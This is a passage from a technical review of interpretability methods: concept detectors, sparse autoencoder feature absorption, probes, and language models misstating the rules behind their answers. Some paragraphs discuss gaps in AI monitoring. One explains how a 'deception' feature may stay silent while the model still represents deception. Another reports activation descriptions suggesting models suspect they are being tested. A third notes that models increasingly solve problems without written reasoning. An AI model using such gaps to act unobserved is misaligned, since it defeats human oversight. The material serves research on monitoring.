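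Transformers in these experiments did better with noise but worse on long parities. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) attributes some of their failures on noisy inputs to a bias toward functions whose output rarely changes when one input bit is flipped. Whether a network uses a hard feature therefore depends on the network's design and training data, as well as on how much the feature adds.

A network can represent some features much more strongly than others even if it uses them equally well. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to report an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard one, the parity of four others. It learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in its activations. The hard feature was almost absent from the two main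 directions of variation. Yet shifting the activations along the hard feature's direction could reverse the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the easy one. An explanation method that considered only the largest differences in activations would have missed a feature that the network used.

Image networks trained on ordinary photographs do, to some extent, rely more on easier features. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) extracted 10,000 features from a 50-layer ImageNet classifier. They counted a feature as complex if linear probes could recover it only in late layers. Colours such as those of sky or grass were simple, while whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex features. Complex features tended to contribute less to the trained network's class scores.

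This pattern was absent after the first pass through the training data. As training continued, the most important features became recoverable in earlier layers. So a feature may become easy to recover because the network uses it, and a correlation between ease and importance doesn't show that ease came first.

### How far the rule follows

Most of these experiments compare two features that predict the same label, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues compare a concept with the class itself, so the experiments support their rule only indirectly. If a network recognizes bedrooms well but beds poorly, the pictures must contain other useful evidence, such as the layout of the room. If that evidence is easier to extract than the bed, the network probably relies on it more than the features' predictivities alone would suggest, which is a good reason to doubt that the bed is the main cause of the prediction.

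A network may still rely on the bed. If layout alone can't separate bedrooms from living rooms, training rewards detecting beds as well, and Paren's first experiment shows that networks can learn a harder feature when the easier one isn't enough. *What shapes feature representations? (2020)* also reports that networks often retain some information about the feature they don't favour, so a probe might detect the bed even if the network favours layout.

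The rule also needs a measure of ease that applies to the network being explained. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, a logistic regression on the raw inputs would predict the parity no better than chance, but the trained network predicted it perfectly. Earlier training can also reverse which feature is easier. Lim and colleagues trained networks to tell dogs from cats in pictures where most cats were dark and most dogs were light. For a network trained from scratch, the label based on colour was more available than the true label both early and late in training. For one pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, the true label was more available throughout, and the network relied on it more.

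## Sparse autoencoder features that miss cases the language model gets right

To train a probe, someone has to think of a concept and label examples of it. Sparse autoencoders, which De Santis and colleagues used to find concepts for their Mechanistic CBM, instead divide a network's activations into a large set of features, which people or language models then name. This can uncover concepts that nobody had thought to look for, but a feature with a convincing name may miss cases of its concept that the language model handles correctly.

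### From activations to named features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes activations for each one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rebuild these activations from a few active features. With a for the activations, it computes

f = σ(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

The first step, the encoder, gives each feature a strength f, and σ sets negative values to zero. The second step, the decoder, multiplies each feature's vector (a column of W₂) by its strength and adds the results. Training makes the copy â as close to a as possible while penalizing active features. One SAE discussed below has about 16,000 features, of which 59 are active on a typical token.

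Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, but the feature may be narrower than the concept they had in mind. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". They consider such splitting fairly harmless because both features are easy to find and together cover the concept.

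### Testing features on first letters

Spelling makes a good test because the right answer is known. Chanin and colleagues gave the language model Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", ending with a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained a linear probe to detect first letters from the model's activations at that word. For each letter, they then took the feature from each SAE whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's direction for that letter.

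None of the SAEs matched the probe's F1 score. SAEs that allowed few active features tended to have first-letter features with high precision and low recall, while those that allowed many tended to have features with low precision and high recall. The best compromise was around 25 to 50 active features in the first half of the model's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half, although results varied a lot between letters.

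The probe has an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on letter labels and the SAE was not. But an explanation that uses the feature's name still depends on what the feature actually detects.

A feature in layer 3 that seems to represent "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81. This means it found at least 68% of the tokens that start with S, and exactly 68% if it never fired on other tokens. One token it misses is "short", even though the language model can spell the word and the probe detects the S in the model's activations.

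A different feature, which responds to variants of the word such as "short" and "SHORT", is active on that token. Its vector has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main S feature's. But it is about five times as active on "short" as the main feature is on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the language model uses this information. They set one feature at a time to zero and measured how far the model's score for S fell, relative to its average score for the other letters. Zeroing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect, but the effect was no longer significant when they first removed the S direction from that feature's vector. The model therefore relied on information about the letter that the SAE had stored in a feature named after a word.

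### Why training produces the gap

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and trace it to the penalty on active features. It arises when one property always comes with another, as "short" always comes with "starts with S". They reproduced it with artificial data in which 25% of the inputs had a general property and 5% had a specific one, always together with the general one.

Suppose each property adds its own direction of length 1 to the activations, p for "starts with S" and s for "short", with p and s perpendicular. The SAE can represent both exactly in two ways, using feature vectors of length 1:

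| | Separate features | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Vector of the "starts with S" feature | p | p |
| Vector of the "short" feature | s | (p + s)/√2 |
| Strengths of the two features on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Average total strength over all inputs | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Recall of the "starts with S" feature | 100% | 80% |

Both versions rebuild the activations perfectly, but absorption has a lower total strength and so a lower penalty. A linear probe along p would still find every S word, so the missing 20% is due entirely to the SAE. Chanin and colleagues' trained SAE found the absorbed solution. It recovered each property correctly when the properties occurred independently.

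In this example, a better-trained SAE would not close the gap, because the gap lowers the sparsity penalty. Real vocabularies contain many such pairs, where one concept implies another, as "dog" implies "animal" and "insult" implies "hostile". *A is for Absorption* describes work by Bussmann and colleagues in which an SAE trained on another SAE's feature vectors split a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

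Absorption limits what a detection gap can show. Ramaswamy and colleagues inferred from such gaps that a network could not have used the concept to make its prediction. The same reasoning applied to the S feature and "short" would imply that the model spells the word without information about its first letter, which the removal experiment contradicts. An explanation that lists the active features would correctly name "short" but misleadingly omit the letter, even though the "short" feature contains that information.

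The same problem affects monitoring. If a feature named "deception" is inactive, the model may still represent deception, because a more specific feature could have absorbed it. Chanin and colleagues mention bias and deceptive behaviour as cases where such gaps would matter.

### How often features are absorbed

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues look for tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main features for the letter are silent. They then remove the other features one at a time. A token counts as a case of absorption if the feature with the largest effect on the spelling points at least slightly in the probe's direction, and its effect is clearly larger than that of the runner-up. The absorption rate is

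(cases of absorption) / (tokens with that letter that the probe classifies correctly)

If the probe correctly identifies 1,000 S tokens, the S features miss 150 of them, and a single other feature clearly takes their place on 60 of those, the absorption rate is 6%, although the S features missed 15%. The rate excludes tokens on which several features share the information or the main feature is only weakly active, so Chanin and colleagues expect it to underestimate absorption.

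Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma and some trained for the study on two other language models. The rate was higher for SAEs with more features and for those that allowed fewer features to be active at once. This is unwelcome because larger and sparser SAEs are supposed to give finer and more readable explanations. The measure does not work after layer 17 of Gemma because by then the model has moved the letter information to the position where it writes its answer.

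A later paper, *Tree SAE* (2026), tries to prevent absorption by building a hierarchy into the SAE's features, which it evaluates on the same first-letter task. It counts a feature as representing a letter if its F1 is above 0.4. A feature with perfect precision can pass that threshold while missing almost three quarters of the tokens that start with the letter, so passing is weak support for using the letter as the feature's name in an explanation.

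### Features against plain probes

First letters are an unusual concept, and SAEs might do better on concepts people want to detect in practice. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes trained on SAE features with ordinary probes trained on the activations, on many text classification datasets. On average, the SAE probes did worse than logistic regression on the activations under all the conditions tested.

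SAE probes beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that combining the two did not consistently beat combining ordinary methods alone. SAEs had also looked promising for finding spurious correlations and badly labelled data, but simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results.

An SAE can't add information to the activations, but it could make a concept easier to learn, for example by providing a ready-made feature for it. The results suggest that on most of these tasks, either the available features didn't help in this way, or the information lost when the SAE reconstructed the activations cancelled out the benefit.

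Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025 when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts of a different kind from those in the training data. The SAEs underperformed on those prompts too, although a detector built on general concepts might be expected to cope well with such a change.

SAEs may still be useful for discovery despite both results, because a probe can detect harmful intent only after someone has decided to look for it. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* says that researchers can reasonably pursue more ambitious versions of SAEs without believing that current ones work well. It also criticizes judging SAEs by how well they rebuild activations. The absorption example supports that criticism, since both versions in the table rebuild the activations perfectly.

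### Scoring the descriptions

An SAE can have far more features than people could name by hand, so researchers often have a language model write the descriptions, which they then need to check. In detection scoring, another model gets a description and a mix of texts, and has to identify the ones that activate the feature.

A variant called fuzzing checks whether the description fits particular words. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a feature described as responding to positions in American football, specifically the tight end. The judge should accept a text in which the words "tight end" are marked and reject a text about coaches in which "about" and "men" are marked.

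Both methods treat the feature's own activity as the correct answer, so they measure how well the description predicts the feature rather than how well the feature detects the concept. Suppose a tenth of all tokens start with S, and the "starts with S" feature fires on three quarters of these and on nothing else. A judge gets 50 tokens that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. Only 2.7% of the tokens that don't activate it start with S, so a judge who applies the description perfectly will make one or two mistakes and score about 99%, even though the feature misses a quarter of the tokens that start with S.

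To find the cases a feature misses, researchers need a test set chosen for the concept, such as a list of words that start with S. Chanin and colleagues point out that most SAE researchers look mainly at the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and that the more rigorous studies have often measured precision but not recall.

A low score is harder to interpret because it can have several causes. The description may be wrong or too broad, the feature may respond to a pattern that no short phrase captures, or the judge may be unable to apply a correct description. In the first two cases, an explanation such as "the model wrote this because its football feature was active" misinforms the reader about what was active. The feature may still have affected the output, just as a badly named concept vector can contribute to a scene classifier's score. A low score also doesn't show that the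 language model lacks the concept, which it may represent in other features.

Even a readable description is limited evidence about what a network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) notes that SAEs, probes and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. For SAE descriptions, one alternative is that a random network would yield equally good ones.

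### Neurons and sentences as alternatives

Work in 2026 has moved in two directions. One is a return to individual neurons, which *Network Dissection* had labelled with concepts in image classifiers. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers wrongly concluded that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and that SAEs are therefore unnecessary. He finds that 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in image networks with newer designs. But that is a judgement about what a neuron responds to, and a neuron could be easy to interpret while missing many cases of its concept.

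testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, reports that related work on language models has produced descriptions that predict when neurons fire, but asks which texts this holds for. Descriptions that work on ordinary documents may fail on gibberish or on prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Those unusual inputs are often the ones for which people most need an explanation.

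Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. They chose the neurons partly by their descriptions and didn't train them further. The neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar texts, but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is similar to the earlier result for SAEs, in that units found without labels can be useful detectors but trained probes are usually better.

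The other direction gives up the fixed list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences and a second copy to rebuild the activation from those sentences. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

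FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h is the activation, ĥ the rebuilt version and h̄ the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1. Their trained models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The text is a bottleneck and shares a known weakness of concept bottleneck models. The reconstruction target doesn't require the sentences to be true, or even readable, as long as the second model can decode them. To keep them readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries of text, then penalize the describing model for drifting too far. The descriptions still contain invented details. For a passage that mentions a historical dynasty, for example, a description may name a king who isn't in the passage.

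Here the description includes something that is absent, which is the opposite mistake from absorption, where a feature misses something that is present. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the invented details usually fit the general theme, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

The researchers also tested whether the described content affects the output. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the description of its activations suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was large enough, the rhyme changed as intended about half the time. So the description had identified something that influences the choice of rhyme.

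For some of the most important uses, nobody can calculate precision or recall. For example, the descriptions sometimes indicate that a model suspects it is being tested even when the model hasn't said so, and there is no independent record of what it suspects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions are more common in tests than in real use and become rarer when the tests are made more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something related to being tested, but it doesn't show how many cases they miss.

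### How researchers now judge these tools

Researchers still use SAEs, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool and introduces a new variant. But the leading research groups expect less from breaking a network down completely into named parts. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them.

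A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change on Anthropic's team in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to aim mainly at fully understanding a model's mechanisms, and now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that reading what models write is becoming less informative. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

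With less written reasoning to check against, tools for reading activations are more urgently needed and their gaps are more serious. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on methods that translate activations into text, but Lindsey thinks they are still too unreliable to be the main safeguard.

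## Language models that predict correctly but misstate the rule

A researcher or a second model names a sparse autoencoder feature, but a language model can also explain its own answers by stating the rule behind them. Anyone can test the stated rule by applying it to new cases and comparing the results with the model's answers. In several studies, the two often differ.

### Forty-eight rules with known conditions

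*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) tested language models on 48 artificial concepts. Each concept is a rule that decides whether an item "helps" or "hurts". An item has seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and at most three or four of them matter. Depending on the rule, an item helps if it meets all the conditions (AND), any of them (OR), or at least a certain number, such as two out of three.

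Liu and colleagues gave four open-weight models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, 100 or 200 labelled items. The models labelled new items directly in one test and wrote down the rule in another, where the instructions stated how the rule's conditions combine. The examples contained enough information to identify the rule in almost every case. When Liu and colleagues checked every rule of the permitted kinds, only the true one fit the examples in 47 of 48 cases with 100 examples, and in all 48 with 200.

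The table gives the range across the four models. Guessing would label 50% of the new items correctly.

| Type of rule | New items labelled correctly (%) | Correct when applying the stated rule (%) | Rules stated correctly (%) | Average number of attributes named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 72–83 | 52–63 | 0–6 | 7.2–7.5 |
| OR | 69–80 | 50–51 | 0 | 6.9–7.5 |
| At least m of K conditions | 67–73 | 51–53 | 0 | 6.6–7.5 |

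The models named nearly every attribute as relevant, and none ever listed exactly the right ones. They also tended to allow too many levels for the relevant attributes.

Extra conditions can make a stated rule much less accurate. Suppose an item helps if attribute 1 is medium or high and attribute 5 is low or medium. A model states both conditions correctly but adds that attribute 2, which is irrelevant, must be low or medium. Attribute 2 is high in a third of the items that help, so the stated rule rejects them. If the model adds a similar condition for each of the five irrelevant attributes, its rule accepts only (2/3)⁵, or 13%, of the items that help. The rule still rejects every item that hurts, so its accuracy is 57% on a test with equal numbers of both.

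Adding extra conditions with OR makes a rule too permissive. Five of them would accept all but (1/3)⁵, or 0.4%, of the items that hurt, and accuracy would be 50%. Both results are close to those in the table. So a stated rule can perform little better than chance even though it contains every correct condition.

Liu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of answer item by item and found that the stated rule gave the wrong answer for 32% to 39% of the items the model had labelled correctly. Random answers would have been wrong for about half, so the stated rules retained some information. But a rule that contradicts so many of a model's correct answers can't accurately describe how the model reached them.

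### Hints and training

Liu and colleagues then told the models which attributes were relevant. This raised the share of correctly stated AND rules to between 19% and 84%, but the share for OR rules stayed at zero. When the models also received the permitted levels, which together with the attributes make up the complete rule, they stated most AND and OR rules correctly.

Adding one wrong level to each condition of the suggested rules made recovery worse in 11 of 12 combinations of model and rule type. For Mistral-24B on OR rules, recovery fell from 100% to 16%. The examples contradicted the altered rules, so the models seem to have accepted a suggested rule without checking it properly. Asking them to reason step by step or revise their first attempt didn't consistently help.

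Training helped far more. Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,000 rules of the "at least m of K" type and tested it on new ones.

| Training | New items labelled correctly (%) | Rules stated correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 0 |
| Stating rules only | 50 | 96 |
| Stating rules and labelling items | 98 | 97 |

The model trained on both tasks also stated 94% of AND rules and 98% of OR rules correctly, although neither type was in its training data. Even a small model can therefore learn to describe rules of this kind.

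The results don't show that the model labels items using the rule it states. The model trained only to state rules did so almost perfectly but labelled items at chance level, so learning to state a rule doesn't automatically teach a model to apply it. That training may simply have made the model less likely to answer with a label. The jointly trained model could likewise have learned two separate skills that happen to give consistent answers.

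### Right answers from similar examples

*MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) had already found that some of the leading models of the time predicted correctly more often than they stated the rule correctly. The rules in its tests transform short lists of numbers. For example, one turns [A, B, C] into [B+C, B+C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. After five examples with lists of three numbers, Claude 3.5 transformed 79% of new lists correctly but stated only 44% of the rules correctly. GPT-4o's figures were 68% and 41%.

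Part of this gap exists because a rule has to be right for every list, while a prediction has to be right for only one. Li and colleagues also didn't verify that the five examples fit only one rule. Liu and colleagues later did verify this for their own examples.

Li and colleagues propose that the models rely on examples similar to the new case. A model given an example in which [3, 3, 7] becomes [10, 10, 7] already has something close to the answer for [3, 4, 7]. In their test with lists of five numbers, GPT-4o was right 84% of the time when every number in the examples was within 1 of the corresponding number in the new list, and 49% of the time when none was.

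Similarity clearly helps, but 49% is still high for a task that requires five correct numbers. Another result suggests that the model combined several examples. When Li and colleagues corrupted one of three examples, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66% to 15%. If the model had relied only on the most similar example, its accuracy should have fallen less, because the corrupted example would be the most similar one only about a third of the time.

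The models' success was also partly local. In one setting, when GPT-4o got a list right, it also got more than 90% of the lists close to it right. In another, it got only about half of all possible lists right. In such cases the model may have no general rule to state.

### Failing to state a rule and failing to use it

A model fails to state a rule if its answers follow the rule but its description of the rule is wrong. It fails to use a rule if it has the correct description but still answers incorrectly. To tell these failures apart, researchers can give the model the true rule and see whether its answers improve. They also need to test the model on many different cases without giving it the rule, because a few correct answers don't show that it follows the rule.

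*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a few correct answers can be. In each puzzle, a solver must infer from three examples how to transform a grid of coloured cells. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of ten new grids for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%.

When Liu and colleagues gave the models the true rule in the format the models had been asked to write, they labelled 64% to 99% of items correctly. The models could therefore use a rule much better than they could state one. But without being given the rule, they labelled only 67% to 83% of items correctly, so they weren't reliably following it. Their bad descriptions probably reflect incomplete learning as well as difficulty putting the rule into words.

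In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found both kinds of mismatch in grid puzzles. They asked OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the rule and the transformed grid in the same reply. When the models received the puzzles as pictures, they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid (40.0% versus 29.2% of puzzles for o3).

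When the puzzles were in text form, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that the designers hadn't intended. The figure for people was about 7%, although many of their rules were too unclear to classify. In one puzzle, the solver had to output the middle colour. Claude's rule was instead to find the least frequent of the numbers that encode the colours and choose the second smallest of those, which happened to give the right answer.

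A misstated rule may still accurately describe what the model did. Beger and colleagues found that the model's grid matched its stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined, whether or not the grid was correct. This is some evidence that models can describe rules they have inferred, but it is limited because a model that writes a rule and an answer together can make one fit the other.

In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested six models in text games where, for example, the player must infer from earlier episodes which weapon defeats a guardian. Models that described the rules better also tended to play more efficiently (correlation 0.54). Yet some models succeeded fairly often even though their descriptions scored close to zero. In at least one kind of game, the models seem to have copied items from the examples without inferring the rule.

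### When the explanation is part of the answer

Asking for an explanation can also change the prediction. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested four multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text. Each model was given one or five labelled pictures of each class and asked to classify a new picture, with or without an explanation. The explanations ranged from ordinary sentences to statements in description logic, a formal language for defining classes.

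Average accuracy fell from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% with description logic. Most of the drop came from one small model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which fell from 95.1% to 83.0%. The other three models lost 0.8 percentage points on average, and one of them improved slightly. The result is weak evidence that explaining generally makes predictions worse.

The drop in accuracy measures how much having to explain worsens the predictions, but not how good the explanations are. To measure that, Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues had another model score the explanations from 1 to 5. The average score for logical coherence was 4.84 for explanations in ordinary sentences and 2.97 for those in description logic. The description logic explanations also mentioned fewer of the important things visible in the picture.

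The model's answers were more often correct when its explanations named features that distinguish the chosen class from the alternatives. This is partly expected, because features that support a wrong class are harder to find. The judge saw only the picture and the model's reply, so a high score doesn't show that the model used the features it named.

### Evidence from stronger models

The four models in Liu and colleagues' main experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated it with the strongest models of 2026. Tests of newer models suggest that finding a hidden rule remains much harder than using a known one. In *Witness* (2026), a set of puzzle games, being told the true rules raised Anthropic's Opus 5's score from 59.9 to 97.8 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra's from 63.7 to 98.6. Equally long instructions that didn't reveal the rules added only about 4 to 5 points.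 The models played without extended reasoning, which may have made the rules harder to find.

*DiG-bench* (2026) reports a similar effect for a Gemini model, which beat 69 of 70 games when given the rules and 18 without them. But beating a game doesn't show whether a model could have described the rules it discovered.

*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) scores explanations as well as predictions. GPT-5.5 had a lower normalized prediction error than Claude Opus 4.7 (0.002 against 0.01), but their explanations scored about the same (0.59 against 0.61). In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), jurors from a linguistics olympiad graded the rules that models wrote to explain their solutions. The strongest models reached medal level but tended to miss broad patterns that human contestants sometimes described correctly. Grading only the final answers made this weakness easy to overlook.

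Better models may not solve the problem for every concept. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one model label texts according to a concept and a second model infer the labeling instruction from the labels. They then checked whether the inferred instruction produced the same labels on new texts. Across about 1,200 concepts, models could convey local patterns such as "joke ends with surprise". The trend suggested that stronger models might also convey properties of a whole text, such as a story's coherent worldbuilding.

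For concepts tied to identity and social groups, such as "comic voice", the trend levelled off at low agreement. This is an extrapolation, and it concerns communication between models, not a model's description of its own predictions. But people agreed at least moderately on 76% of the concepts that the models struggled to convey, so most are meaningful to people even if models can't yet turn them into usable instructions.

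## What the cases share, and when the explanation is circular

The study of stated rules is the last of eight cases in which a named concept fits an output less well than the explanation implies. The table shows whether each case suggests that the model computes the concept first, the class first, or both from shared evidence.

| Case | Who or what detects the concept | How researchers measured the gap | Reading the evidence favours |
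|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Linear detectors attached to an image network | Normalized average precision of concepts and scenes | Shared evidence for many small objects, undecided for beds |
| Birds | Concept scores of bottleneck models | Species accuracy beside agreement with each picture's labels | Class-first, or shared evidence from the head |
| Faces and birds with machine labels | Concept scores trained on a vision-language model's labels | Class F1 beside concept AUC | Shared evidence, since random words work almost as well |
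| Melanoma | Doctors, and networks trained on their labels | Agreement between doctors, AUC for networks | Undecided |
| Text classifiers | Probes attached to the classifier | Probe accuracy as concept and class become more correlated | The probe uses the class, and the classifier's own order is open |
| Synthetic data | The trained network | Reliance on easy and hard features, compared with the best classifier | Shared evidence, with the easier feature favoured |
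| Sparse autoencoders | Named features | F1 of the feature beside that of a probe | Concept-first, although the feature misses the concept |
| Stated rules | The language model, in words | Accuracy of its answers beside that of its stated rule | None of the three, since the answers don't follow the rule |

The measured concept score is certain to be a step on the way to the output only in the bottleneck models. Researchers attach probes, linear detectors and sparse autoencoders to a finished network, and these tools can make errors that the network does not. In the first-letter experiment, the feature for "S" missed the word "short" even though the language model used the word's first letter. A gap measured with an attached tool is therefore weak evidence about the order of computation. The best evidence that a network identifies the class first comes from the bird experiments, and it rests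 mainly on where in the picture the scores came from and how the labels were made, and much less on the size of the gap.

### A reliable class from unreliable concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues call learnability a necessary condition for a correct explanation. A small calculation shows that this isn't true in general.

Suppose half the pictures in a set show bedrooms and half show other rooms. A network has a detector for each of 15 concepts, such as a bed, a pillow and a bedside lamp. Each concept is present in 80% of the bedrooms and 20% of the other rooms, and within each kind of room the concepts occur independently of one another. Each detector is right 80% of the time, whether or not its concept is present, and the detectors make their mistakes independently.

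In a bedroom, a detector says yes if the concept is present and the detector is right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), or if the concept is absent and the detector is wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). A single reading therefore agrees with the class 68% of the time. If the network answers "bedroom" whenever at least 8 of the 15 detectors say yes, the probability that it is right is

Σ C(15, j) · 0.68ʲ · 0.32¹⁵⁻ʲ = 0.929, summed over j = 8 to 15

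where C(15, j) is the number of ways to choose j detectors out of 15. The network computes the class only from the concepts, so it is concept-first by construction. Yet it is right about the class 93% of the time and about each concept only 80% of the time.

Even knowing the class would not make the concept readings more accurate. In a bedroom, a "yes" reading is correct 94% of the time (0.64/0.68) and a "no" reading is correct 50% of the time (0.16/0.32). Since neither is wrong more than half the time, overriding a reading would not help, and accuracy stays at 80%.

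The gap looks much larger in normalized average precision, the measure used for scenes. Suppose the network ranks pictures by their number of yes votes, and each detector's vote depends on a graded score. Suppose also that the scores for pictures with and without the concept follow bell curves of equal width. At a base rate of 1/365, normalized average precision is then about 37.5% for the class and 6% for each concept. By coincidence, these figures are close to the medians that Ramaswamy and colleagues found for scenes and concepts. A network that works by voting could therefore produce a gap of that size, though the example doesn't show that their scene classifier works this way.

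The example makes generous assumptions, however. If all 15 detectors fail on the same fifth of the pictures, the vote is right only 80% of the time and the gap disappears. Some shared failures are likely in practice, because a dark or blurred photograph affects every detector. The more the detectors' mistakes overlap, the harder it is to explain a large gap as the result of combining weak concepts.

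The example also supports only an explanation that names the concepts together. The bed reading alone agrees with the class 68% of the time. Changing it would reverse the vote only when the other 14 readings split evenly, which happens in about 8% of pictures. "Bedroom, because of the bed" would therefore be a misleading explanation of most predictions, even though the network does use its bed detector.

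A rule that requires several concepts at once needs more accurate detectors. If "bedroom" required a bed, a pillow and a lamp, a network with independent detectors that were each right in 80% of bedrooms would recognize only 51% of them (0.8³). To recognize 93%, it would need each detector to be right in 97.6% of bedrooms.

Whether or not the mistakes are independent, such a rule can't find bedrooms more often than its detectors find the hardest required concept in them. So the condition that Ramaswamy and colleagues propose holds, in a slightly weaker form, for concepts that the network requires. To apply it, researchers would have to measure how often the concepts are detected in pictures of the class, because beds, for example, may be larger and easier to see in bedrooms than in the whole dataset.

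### What the concept scores must contain together

For weak concepts that add up, a limit applies to all the scores jointly. It follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing a signal can't add information about its source. Let Y be the true class, Ĉ the full list of concept scores and Ŷ the network's output. If the network computes Ŷ from Ĉ alone, then

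I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; Ĉ)

where I is mutual information. The concept scores together must contain at least as much information about the class as the output does, but the theorem sets no minimum for any single score.

In the example, the output contains 0.63 bits of information about the class, out of a possible 1 bit, and each reading contains 0.096 bits. Since the readings are independent within each kind of room, their combined information is at most the sum of their separate amounts. Six readings would give at most 0.57 bits, so no classifier using only six of these concepts could match the vote. An explanation must include at least seven to account for the output's accuracy.

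That count assumes that the contributions are independent. In the parity experiments with synthetic data, no single bit carried any information about the answer, but the bits together determined it, so adding up their separate contributions would have suggested that they were useless.

The inequality also limits what the scores can get from the true concepts. If they depend on the picture only through the named concepts C, the output cannot contain more information about the class than C does:

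I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C)

The digit experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues violates this limit, because its class predictions beat guessing even though the true concept labels contained no information about the class. They trained the concept detector without any odd-even labels, so the extra information didn't require a network that detects the class first.

A similar limit applies to a class-first network. If it computes a concept score only from its output, the score can't contain more information about the concept than the output does. In the bedroom example, a reading contains 0.28 bits about its concept and the output contains 0.23, so the reading can't have come from the output alone. The bottleneck models trained on species lists don't pass a test like this, because they agreed with the workers' labels no better than a lookup from the correct species would.

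This test is less conclusive for a real network, which may have a detailed internal representation of the class. A score computed from that representation could contain more information than the final answer "bedroom".

### Three faults behind a bad concept score

A concept score can be bad because its order is reversed, because it depends on the class, or because it is imprecise. These faults affect an explanation differently, but scores with different faults may have nearly the same overall accuracy.

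In the class-first case, or reversed order, the model infers the concept from the class, but the explanation presents the class as inferred from the concept. In a bottleneck model, the output still depends on the concept score, but that score reflects a judgement about the class and is only labelled as a concept.

Class dependence means that a detector uses evidence for the class in addition to, or instead of, evidence for the concept. Kumar and colleagues prove that this can be a property of the researcher's probe and not of the network. They also prove that the main classifier may use a concept even when the other features are enough to predict the class. So even if a network could recognize every bedroom from its layout, training might still make it use the bed.

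An imprecise detector responds to the right evidence but makes mistakes. An explanation based on its output can correctly identify why the network made a prediction even if it misdescribes the image. For example, if the network misclassifies a room as a bedroom because its bed detector responded to a sofa, "it detected a bed" correctly describes the cause of the error.

The faults can look similar in the bedroom numbers. In the next table, the first detector copies the answer of a network that is 93% accurate at recognizing rooms as a whole. The second copies that answer in a random half of the pictures and detects the concept with 80% accuracy in the rest. The third always detects the concept with 80% accuracy.

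| Fault | Accuracy on all pictures (%) | Where concept and class agree (%) | Where they disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed order | 76 | 93 | 7 |
| Class dependence | 78 | 86 | 44 |
| Imprecision | 80 | 80 | 80 |

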